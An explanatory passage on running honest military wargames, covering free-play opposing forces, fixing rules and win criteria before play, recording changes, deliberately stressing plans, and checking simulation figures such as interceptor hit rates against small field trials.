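Red needs to be free to defeat Blue's plan. The Naval War College's Halsey programme plays free-running games, three a year for ten weeks each, and had completed more than 100 since 2003, according to an article on the naval website CIMSEC. Senior Navy leaders regularly read the results. The games give Red many chances to surprise people, though they aren't 100 tests of one plan because their players and scenarios differ. If Red wins on the first day, as in Millennium Challenge 2002, the control team can record Blue's defeat as a result and then restart for the rest of the exercise. When software plays Red, a separate team should train new versions against Blue's plan, so that Blue doesn't just learn to beat the old version.

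Before the first move, the director should write down how many games the team will play, what counts as a win, what would justify discarding a game, and where each figure for Red comes from. In the drone example, this would have kept the defeat from being discarded. Downes-Martin also wants the report to record any change made during play, who demanded it, and its likely effects. He recommends that the sponsor not control the game's funding, and that directors ask sponsors what they want, why they want it, why they don't already have it, and when they will leave their post. Officers often move on after a year or two, so the written record may become the only source for the game's assumptions.

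In 2022, the Marine Corps planned to publish unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days. These versions would still omit secret hit rates, but reviewers outside the sponsor's chain of command who have the right clearance could check those rates.

Planners also learn more from runs designed to make the plan fail than from repeated runs under average conditions. Suppose the plan collapses whenever the tankers arrive late, which happens in 5% of runs. If planners leave this to chance, they need 14 runs for a better than even chance of seeing the collapse once, and 59 for a 95% chance. They can see it in the first run by making the tankers late on purpose. They shouldn't count such runs when estimating how often the plan fails, but they can use them to decide what to fix.

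Even a small field trial can reveal an error that thousands of simulated runs would miss. Between the world wars, the US Navy combined its games with analysis and live exercises, according to a CIMSEC series on the period. For the drone plan, suppose the model gives Blue's interceptors an 80% chance of hitting a drone. The Navy fires ten at real drones and hits four. If the 80% were right, four or fewer hits would occur less than 1% of the time, so ten launches are enough to reject the model's figure. The trial wouldn't show how the interceptors would perform against an enemy's jamming or latest software, so the plan should state its assumptions about both.
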